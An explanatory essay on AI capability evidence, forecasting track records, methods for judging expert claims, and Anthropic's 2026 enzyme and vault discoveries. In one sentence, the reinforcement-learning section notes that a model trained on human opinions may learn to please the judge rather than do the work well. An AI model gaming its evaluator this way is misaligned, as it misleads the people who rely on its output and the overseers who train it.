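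Controlled training avoids these problems because the researchers choose the data. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch, each with 0.6 billion weights, on about 1.2 trillion tokens apiece. One model learned from varied text throughout. For another, the researchers replaced the first half of the data with a random tenth of it, repeated ten times, so the model saw the same amount of text but far less variety. For a third, a language model rewrote the first half in more common words and standard forms. The second half of training was the same for all three.

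Zou and colleagues conclude that training data concentrated on a benchmark's patterns raise scores on narrow tests but limit broader improvement, and that varied data generalise better. This fits the contingent view, since a model's training determines what it gets better at. It also shows that training in one area can hold back others, which Epoch AI's simple version leaves out.

The experiment is weaker evidence about current frontier models. They are far larger, and much of their recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Zou and colleagues studied only the earlier stage, in which a model learns from text. To run the corresponding test for reinforcement learning, researchers would train one copy of a finished model on mathematics alone, then compare it with an unchanged copy on law, medicine and reading images. They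 would also need a third copy, trained on varied tasks for the same computing time, to find out how much of any gain came from more practice at reasoning.

### Why mathematics and programming lead

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the steps in each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to how far its score is above or below that average, which is 0.75 above for the two right attempts and 0.25 below for the other six. The process repeats on many other problems.

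This works only if something can mark the attempts cheaply and correctly. A program can compare a number with the right answer, run code against tests or check a proof in Lean millions of times, but it can't judge a legal strategy or a business plan. A person could give an opinion on those, but that is slow and expensive, and a model trained on opinions may learn to please the judge instead of doing the work well. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, because there is no better attempt to reinforce, so developers need many problems that the model can sometimes solve.

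In their October 2025 article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl link the fastest recent gains to problems whose answers are easy to verify. During 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. They add that these gains came largely without bigger training runs.

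Some of this lead may come from how people measure progress. Answers that a program can check during training are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so improvement in mathematics is more visible than improvement in giving advice. But Mertens and colleagues also found gradual gains on many written tasks that no program could mark. Either some skill carries over from checkable tasks, or developers have found other ways to train for tasks that a program can't check.

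### An uneven profile

A general factor can exist alongside large gaps between abilities. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one.

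When the researchers described the tests in words, the best models matched or beat the human range. The models did worse when the same tests were shown as images. On the box test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a written description containing only information already in the picture. The format made no clear difference to people on this test, though only 11 took part.

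People's abilities are also uneven, but in different ways. On a test of completing visual patterns, people got about 81% right with pictures but only about 44% when letters and symbols replaced the shapes. They also found the box test harder when they had to remember their earlier moves. The models received a full record of their moves, yet several still did very badly on the harder image version.

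Some researchers have tried to build this unevenness into a definition. Krakauer writes that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an artificial general intelligence should match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Their definition has ten parts and follows a leading theory of human abilities, which divides intelligence into components such as reasoning and acquired knowledge. Scoring the parts separately reveals weaknesses that an average can hide. A system that can't remember anything from one week to the next can't hold most jobs, but if the ten parts count equally and memory is one of them, it would still score 90% with full marks on the other nine.

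Robots show how much ability depends on the task. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is more impressive than a laboratory demonstration, but at that rate a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would make about 40 mistakes, and sorting parts in a factory is much more predictable than working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Together with METR's estimate of a two-minute time horizon for making coffee, the result suggests that success at one physical job is little evidence of success at another. The two results can't show how fast robots are improving, because METR's estimate was for an older, general-purpose model.

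### What "broad" and "narrow" can each claim

Frontier models are clearly broad, in that a newer one usually beats an older one on most written tests, across quite different subjects. It is no longer reasonable to call them narrow in the way AlphaGo was. The evidence that they have one underlying ability is much weaker. Test scores would also rise together if developers improved many abilities separately, and the few available hints point to that explanation.

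The distinction matters most for work that developers have no reason to target. If the deep explanation is right, a model that improves at mathematics should also get better at, say, cataloguing a local archive, whereas under the contingent explanation that improvement will come only when somebody supplies the training data and pays for the computing time. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers could add this way, and expects models to keep improving quite generally for as long as investment lasts. Under the contingent explanation, a fall in investment would slow progress on every benchmark at once, and the scores would still look as if they depended on a single ability.

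## What insiders and outsiders forecast

People misremember what they used to expect, so the fairest test of whether progress surprised them is to compare their written forecasts with what happened. Since 2022 most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low, and the public's have usually been lower than the experts'. But forecasts of small effects on the economy have held up so far, and some company leaders have promised too much too soon.

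### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probability of dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and of related events in the next few years. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests.

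By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
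| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One result that forecasters thought unlikely is little evidence that they misjudged, but four look like much stronger evidence. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

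Both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on both climate questions. Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

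The institute also asked educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile across all subjects, not only AI. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. An outsider could therefore have done about as well as the experts by looking up past figures and extending the trend, at least on these questions, many of which involved things that change slowly.

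### Experts and the public on the same questions

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks several groups the same questions every month. LEAP (2025) describes one round, with answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, 23% of experts but 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The median expert expected self-driving cars to make 20% of American rideshare trips by then, compared with 12% for the public. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and tended to expect less progress when they disagreed. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts as groups, so working in the industry seems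 to have made little difference to forecasts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares some of its forecasts with results. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the test problems in between, which may account for part of the second rise, but the 2025 score had beaten his forecast a year early. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

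Forecasts like these are easy to misreport. The institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest to reality. An expert certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it should answer 25%, however likely they think the scenario is. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out. Stanford HAI reports that the panel's experts expect AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, but the panel's own figure is 18%.

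### A famous mathematics problem by 2054

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Researchers answered the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

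The question's wording is open to interpretation. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 version concerned long-standing unsolved problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was 27 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the rounds as very similar, so the 2024 respondents probably saw a similar question. If a Millennium problem is only an example, the unit distance result of May 2026 may already count. A stricter reader could wait until the Clay institute awards a prize, but that too would probably happen long before 2054.

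The researchers' median of 2054 allows for an earlier date. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about 4% by September 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast for the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off", was also 7%. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, but on an easier question that also counted AI substantially helping a human mathematician.

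These respondents aren't typical of people who build the leading models. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

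Small changes in wording also produced very different dates. The researchers gave a median of 2042 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so neither date is very reliable.

The changes between rounds are more informative, because AI Impacts kept asking about the same milestone. The forecast date for machines to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Unbiased forecasts should move in both directions as news comes in. These moved earlier each time, which suggests that researchers had been expecting too little progress, although the surveys didn't question the same people.

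Their forecasts for programming were much bolder. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Given the rewrite of Bun, AI may reach that point slightly before 2028, and the forecast is unlikely to be off by decades.

### Forecasts that came close

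The most accurate group was probably the 421 people who gave forecasts for 2025 in a survey. Most found it through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, which some respondents had not taken into account.

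| | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
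| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecast. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark that made a score of 88% very hard to reach, which may explain the shortfall.

Among the AI measures, respondents made their largest relative error on revenue, which they underestimated, partly because the starting figure they were given was out of date. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it, at the top of the growth rates many respondents assumed, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low. They overestimated how much the public would worry.

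Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so their record doesn't support their longer-range forecasts. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risks later in the century.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over the programming of new AI systems and then far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a pace for each measure, where 1 means that progress is on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, which means that progress predicted to take a year takes about 18 months. With data up to July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 0.75.

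The average depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, but weighting every prediction equally would have given 0.75 from the start. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon kept up with the curve they had intended to publish, but was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they did publish, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

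They graded their own work, though they published the predictions and outcomes for others to check. The scenario's most dramatic part, the leap to machines far beyond human ability, isn't due until 2027, and that date was never their average expectation. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Company leaders made bolder forecasts. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In 2025 the best system matched a freelancer on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so on any ordinary reading he was wrong. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and there is about a year left for that to happen.

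Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. That delay is small on a historical scale, but a company that hired or sacked people because of the promise might have had to wait three times as long as planned.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This was a fairly easy forecast, because national output changes slowly and predicting no change does well on such questions. It is also weak evidence of how good anyone thought the models would become, because people who expected weak models and people who expected strong models but slow adoption would both have made it.

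### How far Todd's argument goes

Todd claims that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. His best evidence is revenue, because developers can't raise it by training a model on test questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the largest company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Use of AI at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected, reaching 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of 4%.

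Most of his other examples are benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks favours his conclusion. People writing forecasting questions tend to choose tests that models still fail, since there's nothing to forecast about a saturated one, and developers work hardest on the same well-known tests. Naam's comparison of METR's tasks with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that some panel members might have been too optimistic if they had instead forecast the length of job an agent could complete 80% of the time in an ordinary office.

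"Almost everyone" is also too strong. In early 2025, the newsletter readers correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for that December, while Todd, writing months later, expected 32% a year after that. The readers' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Eighteen months is a short period, and a longer one would have included Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which counts against the claim.

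Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, a steady gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant factor, so the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose the score starts at 2% and the odds double every three months. The score after three months is about 4%, and someone who extends that in a straight line will expect 15% after 21 months, when the actual score will be 72%.

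His evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that most forecasters underestimated AI companies' income and progress on prominent benchmarks. It doesn't show that they underestimated AI's effect on work outside those companies.

### Why impressions lag

A forecast depends partly on what the forecaster thinks AI can do today. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, formerly a leading AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, described a growing gap in how people understand AI's current abilities. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he thinks many people form a lasting opinion from one session with the free version of ChatGPT.

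A current product may contain an old model. Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, two years earlier, which made it a model of GPT-4o's generation. People assume that the AI they can talk to is the best one, so a video of it failing a simple question looks like evidence about all AI. Yet at that time, OpenAI's paid coding agent could reorganise a large program in an hour.

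Paying for the best model closes only part of the gap. Karpathy points out that the fastest gains have come in programming, mathematics and research, where answers are easy to check and business customers pay well. People who use AI to write letters or ask for advice have seen much less change. Their only mistake may be to assume that everyone else's experience is similar.

Heavy users have a distorted view too. Karpathy, who says he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents, joked that people in his position suffer from "AI psychosis". Frequent use shows people what a model can do, but they can still misjudge how much they gain from it. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

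Experts in other subjects can also be unaware of what AI can now do. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine mathematical work that would once have taken him weeks. He says in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that most mathematicians don't realise this is possible, though this is only his impression of his colleagues.

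*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, February 2026) reports that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He said he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. OpenAI's unit distance result came three months later, and other mathematicians soon adapted its main technique to disprove another conjecture. Hairer's remark may have been a fair account of the evidence in February, but it was a poor guide to the rest of the year. The student had asked about the future, so the answer needed to account for how fast the models were improving as well as what they had already done.

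### What opinion surveys ask

Surveys suggest that the public is less optimistic than experts about AI's effects. In Pew Research Center surveys reported by Stanford HAI, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

These questions are about whether AI will be good for people, not whether it will be capable. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most office work may call its effect bad for that reason. In the same material, 64% of the public expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts, so the public expects more disruption to employment than experts do.

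Older surveys show that outsiders do not always expect too little. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans surveyed in 2018 gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by 2026, much sooner than experts did. In another study from that year, the median non-expert put the 50% date at 2039 and the median expert at 2061. The 2026 date now looks too early, since the best model completes only 12% of the work on GDPx. Perhaps people expect more when asked about thinking machines in general than when asked about a particular score or a share of working hours. This is only a guess, because the older and newer surveys are also seven years apart and sampled people differently.

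Few surveys ask what AI can do now. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it hadn't trained for. The sample is small, and two people who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether a system meets that definition. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents a survey of what people who work in national security believe AI can do. They are outsiders to machine learning but not typical of the public.

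No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of the public about specific current AI abilities and then scored the answers for accuracy. A pollster could easily do this by listing tasks with known results, such as fixing a reported bug, proving an open conjecture or drawing a floor plan for a client, and asking how often the best current model succeeds at each. The answers would show whether outsiders underestimate AI in every field, or underestimate it in mathematics and overestimate it in office work.

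## How a non-specialist can judge a claim

Outsiders have to rely on people who know more than they do to learn what AI can do, and those people often disagree. Most outsiders can't settle the disagreement by working through the technical evidence, but they can find out who ran a test, who gains from the answer, and whether earlier claims by the person making the claim held up.

### Choosing between experts

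In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement among other experts, what qualified people think of their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

If one expert keeps answering objections and the other ignores them, a layperson who can't follow the arguments still has a reason to favour the first. But Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may just be good at debating. Some arguments about AI are easy to check. Anyone could confirm Thomas Bloom's objection that GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions were already in print. Other arguments depend on facts that companies keep secret, such as what a model trained on, so even a well-informed critic may be guessing.

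Agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views separately. Goldman points out that a second person's agreement adds nothing if that person would repeat whatever the first one says, true or false. For example, the untested explanation of batch normalization gained no support when a second paper called it well known. The agreement that followed the 2012 ImageNet contest was stronger evidence, because each team that switched to convolutional networks tested them in its own entry.

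Credentials show that qualified people think someone is competent, but only in a particular subject. Hinton was as well qualified as anyone to predict how neural networks would improve, but he has admitted that he knew too little about what radiologists do. Anyone who says AI will replace an occupation needs to understand both AI and the occupation.

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so an outsider who ignored them all would lose most of the first-hand knowledge. Their financial stake is a good reason to want an independent check, but the check may well confirm the claim, as it did when Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond with its own. Critics can also have a stake if they have built a reputation on predicting failure. People on either side deserve more trust when they admit something embarrassing, as OpenAI did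 when it retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Track records are often the most useful of the five. You may not understand an astronomer's calculations, but if she predicts an eclipse on a certain day, you can look at the sky that day. You can check forecasts about AI the same way if they include a date and a measure. Otherwise, the forecaster can always say that a failed prediction was just early. A good record is most informative about questions of the same kind. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

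Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that expert opinion deserves its usual weight, because experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than chance. The programmers in METR's first trial, who misjudged how AI affected their own speed, fit this view. But his argument gives much more reason to distrust experts' impressions and predictions than to doubt a measurement that other people can repeat.

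A track record helps only if outsiders can tell when an expert was right. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls subjects where outsiders can't tell "cognitive islands". They can't test expertise in such a subject, either directly or through a connected subject, so only experts can recognise other experts. Morality and art are possible examples. Someone who picks a bad expert in one of these subjects, then asks that expert whom else to trust, may end up with a group of bad experts who confirm one another, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber.

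Outsiders can judge much of machine learning because they can see whether a program forecast the weather correctly, and because other fields supply tests such as formal proof or CASP, a blind contest in predicting protein structures. But they will find it much harder to judge whether a new research direction is promising or whether mathematicians can learn anything from a proof.

Using Goldman's five sources also takes some expertise. For example, you need to know what data two researchers relied on to tell whether they reached their views independently. A non-specialist therefore won't always be able to identify the better expert, but can often use the sources to see that a claim has less support than it seems to.

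### How much a result should change your mind

Goldman's point about agreement is really a point about probability, and the same reasoning applies to any new evidence. Start with the probability p that a claim is true. Then estimate how likely you would be to see the evidence if the claim were true (a) and if it were false (b). Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

new probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

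Suppose a company says its model can do a certain job, and you give this a 30% chance of being true. The company then publishes a good result from its own test. You would expect that 95% of the time if the claim were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because the company chose the test and could have kept quiet about a bad result. The probability rises to about 40%:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 = 0.40

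Now suppose that, instead, an independent group repeats the test with new questions and gets a good result. You would expect this 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The probability rises to about 77%:

0.3 × 0.80 / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

The replication is stronger evidence because it would rarely succeed if the claim were false. A failed replication would lower the probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 9%. If the company had every chance to publish a good result and didn't, that is also evidence against the claim, and the probability falls to 5% using the first set of numbers.

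Mistaking repetition for independent agreement can lead to a large error. If ten employees praise the model after seeing the same internal test, you have only one result, so the probability should still be 40%. Counting their praise as ten separate results would raise it to 98%.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the final estimate depends on the starting one. If you gave the claim a 10% chance at first, the company's result would raise it to 15%, and the replication would then raise it to 47%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the claim. How often similar claims have held up is usually a better starting point than a first impression.

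### Questions to ask, in order

The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **What exactly did they test?** "It can do legal work" might refer to an exam, a search through documents or advice to a client. Until you know which, you can't judge the claim.
2. **Who ran the test, and what do they gain from the result?** In the example above, a good result from an independent group was worth far more than one from the company.
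3. **Could the system or its developers have known the answers?** If so, memory may look like ability. A secret test gives less protection when the developer has the solutions, as OpenAI does for many FrontierMath problems.
4. **What did they compare it with?** A new method can beat an old one just because nobody tuned the old one. Comparisons with people depend on which people, as the bar exam showed.
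5. **Which model and harness did they use, and at what cost?** The product you can buy may contain an older model, or the result may have needed thousands of copies running at once.
6. **What would failure have looked like, and how often did it happen?** If no result could have counted against the claim, a success means little. One success shows that something is possible, but you need to know about the failures to estimate how reliable it is.
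7. **Does the conclusion go further than the test?** If it does, reduce it to what the test supports. What remains may still be important.

Someone determined to be unimpressed could use these seven questions to reject almost any claim. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper on how journalists can handle conflicting experts uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. The remaining questions are meant to keep readers from dismissing a real advance.

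8. **Is your own experience with a current model?** A free chatbot or voice assistant may be two years behind the best one. Its mistakes are then poor evidence about the new claim.
9. **Does the objection apply to this result?** The critics of GPT-5's Erdős answers were right, but that was no reason to doubt a new proof months later.
10. **Would people pass the same test?** Plenty of people get the car-wash question wrong too.
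11. **What result would change your mind?** Write it down before the next announcement, so that you can't raise the standard afterwards.

There is some evidence that short training improves judgements of probability. In a 2016 study by Welton Chang and colleagues, volunteers forecasting world events received less than an hour of training, which included how to start from the record of similar cases. Their forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. The gain was modest, the volunteers were keen enough to enter a forecasting tournament, and the study did not test whether they could judge claims about AI.

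In a more direct experiment, researchers would show outsiders a mix of past AI claims, some that held up and some that failed, and give the questions to only half of the participants. They would have to count both the failed claims people believed and the sound claims people doubted, because a list that made people doubt everything would look very effective on the failed claims alone.

### The enzyme system in September 2026

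On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The system, which occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats attracted a lot of attention because biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as an unusual set of repeats.

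*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a test in which about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases from public DNA databases. They selected about 3,500 candidates, then narrowed those to the 20 most promising. One copy noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.

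Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, first in data from another group's 2022 experiment and later in *E. coli* bacteria to which they had added the DNA. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules.

Six Anthropic employees wrote the preprint, and outside reviewers had not yet assessed it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that Anthropic released his remarks. However, the databases are public, so other biologists can check that the repeats exist.

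A non-specialist can compare the claim with what biologists had already published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 study had described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in one virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. The new part was recognising the repeats and proposing that the repeats, the enzyme and the neighbouring gene belong together.

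It is hard to say what would have counted as failure, because Anthropic asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, and among 200,000 some were bound to look interesting. The company built its announcement around one of the 20 finalists. Laboratory results for the other 19 would give a better idea of how good Claude's judgement is.

Some conclusions went well beyond the tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* omitted that caution. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the preliminary results don't demonstrate gene editing.

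### The Copenhagen group's account

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that, days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had never published them. Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also said the system was nothing like CRISPR.

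Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic used his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more in advance and directed the search more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic says it did not train the model on user transcripts, and there is no established evidence that it used his unpublished work.

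The match alone is weak evidence of a leak. Mestre's team found the repeats in 2022, so a thorough search could evidently find them without his drafts. Suppose you start by thinking a leak is 10% likely, and that Claude would report this system 90% of the time if there was a leak and 50% of the time if there wasn't. The match then raises the probability of a leak to only about 17%. Amodei has also said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system.

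In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer evidence that Claude really noticed the pattern. Their session transcripts show it examining the DNA directly, and they trace its reaction to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated sequences. This makes it less likely that Claude recited something from a thesis. The thesis could still have influenced it more subtly, because Singh's experiment with leaked programming answers suggests that exposure to an answer can help a model even when it can't repeat that answer.

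The transcripts also don't show how much the scientists contributed before the search began. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Outsiders could judge this contribution better if they had the exact prompts and a list of everything else the team gave the agents.

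Outside biologists could also run a blind test. They would choose several systems that are in public databases but that they have never published or shown to a chatbot, then give Claude the same broad instruction. The share it found would be a success rate rather than a single success, and a leak couldn't explain the results.

Both sides could be right about novelty. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the full system could be new to the scientific literature but already known to his team in Copenhagen. If his account is correct, the biology is also more credible, because his team saw the same pattern.

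The exaggerated headlines are a poor reason to dismiss the result. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that letting a model decide what is interesting in the data is a real shift from asking it to analyse a particular dataset. The most modest version of the claim is that AI agents directed by experts found a pattern that published studies had missed. The evidence for that is fairly good, apart from the possibility of a leak.

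### A second result and a second complaint

In November Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find vaults in bacteria and viruses. Vaults are hollow protein structures, already known from animals and plants, whose function is still unknown. According to the Russian report *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude searched 15 billion proteins and helped choose 44 genes to test. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the scientists could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures.

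This is stronger evidence than the September result, because each choice could fail in the laboratory and Anthropic reported how many did. The seven successes are 16% of the genes tested, but it's hard to say whether that is good without knowing the success rate for genes chosen by a biologist or a simple program.

Outside scientists again disagreed about how much credit Claude deserves. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said earlier research had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria and their viruses, so the real advance was confirming by experiment that they form vaults. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently become a project adviser, found it hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the company's vast resources.

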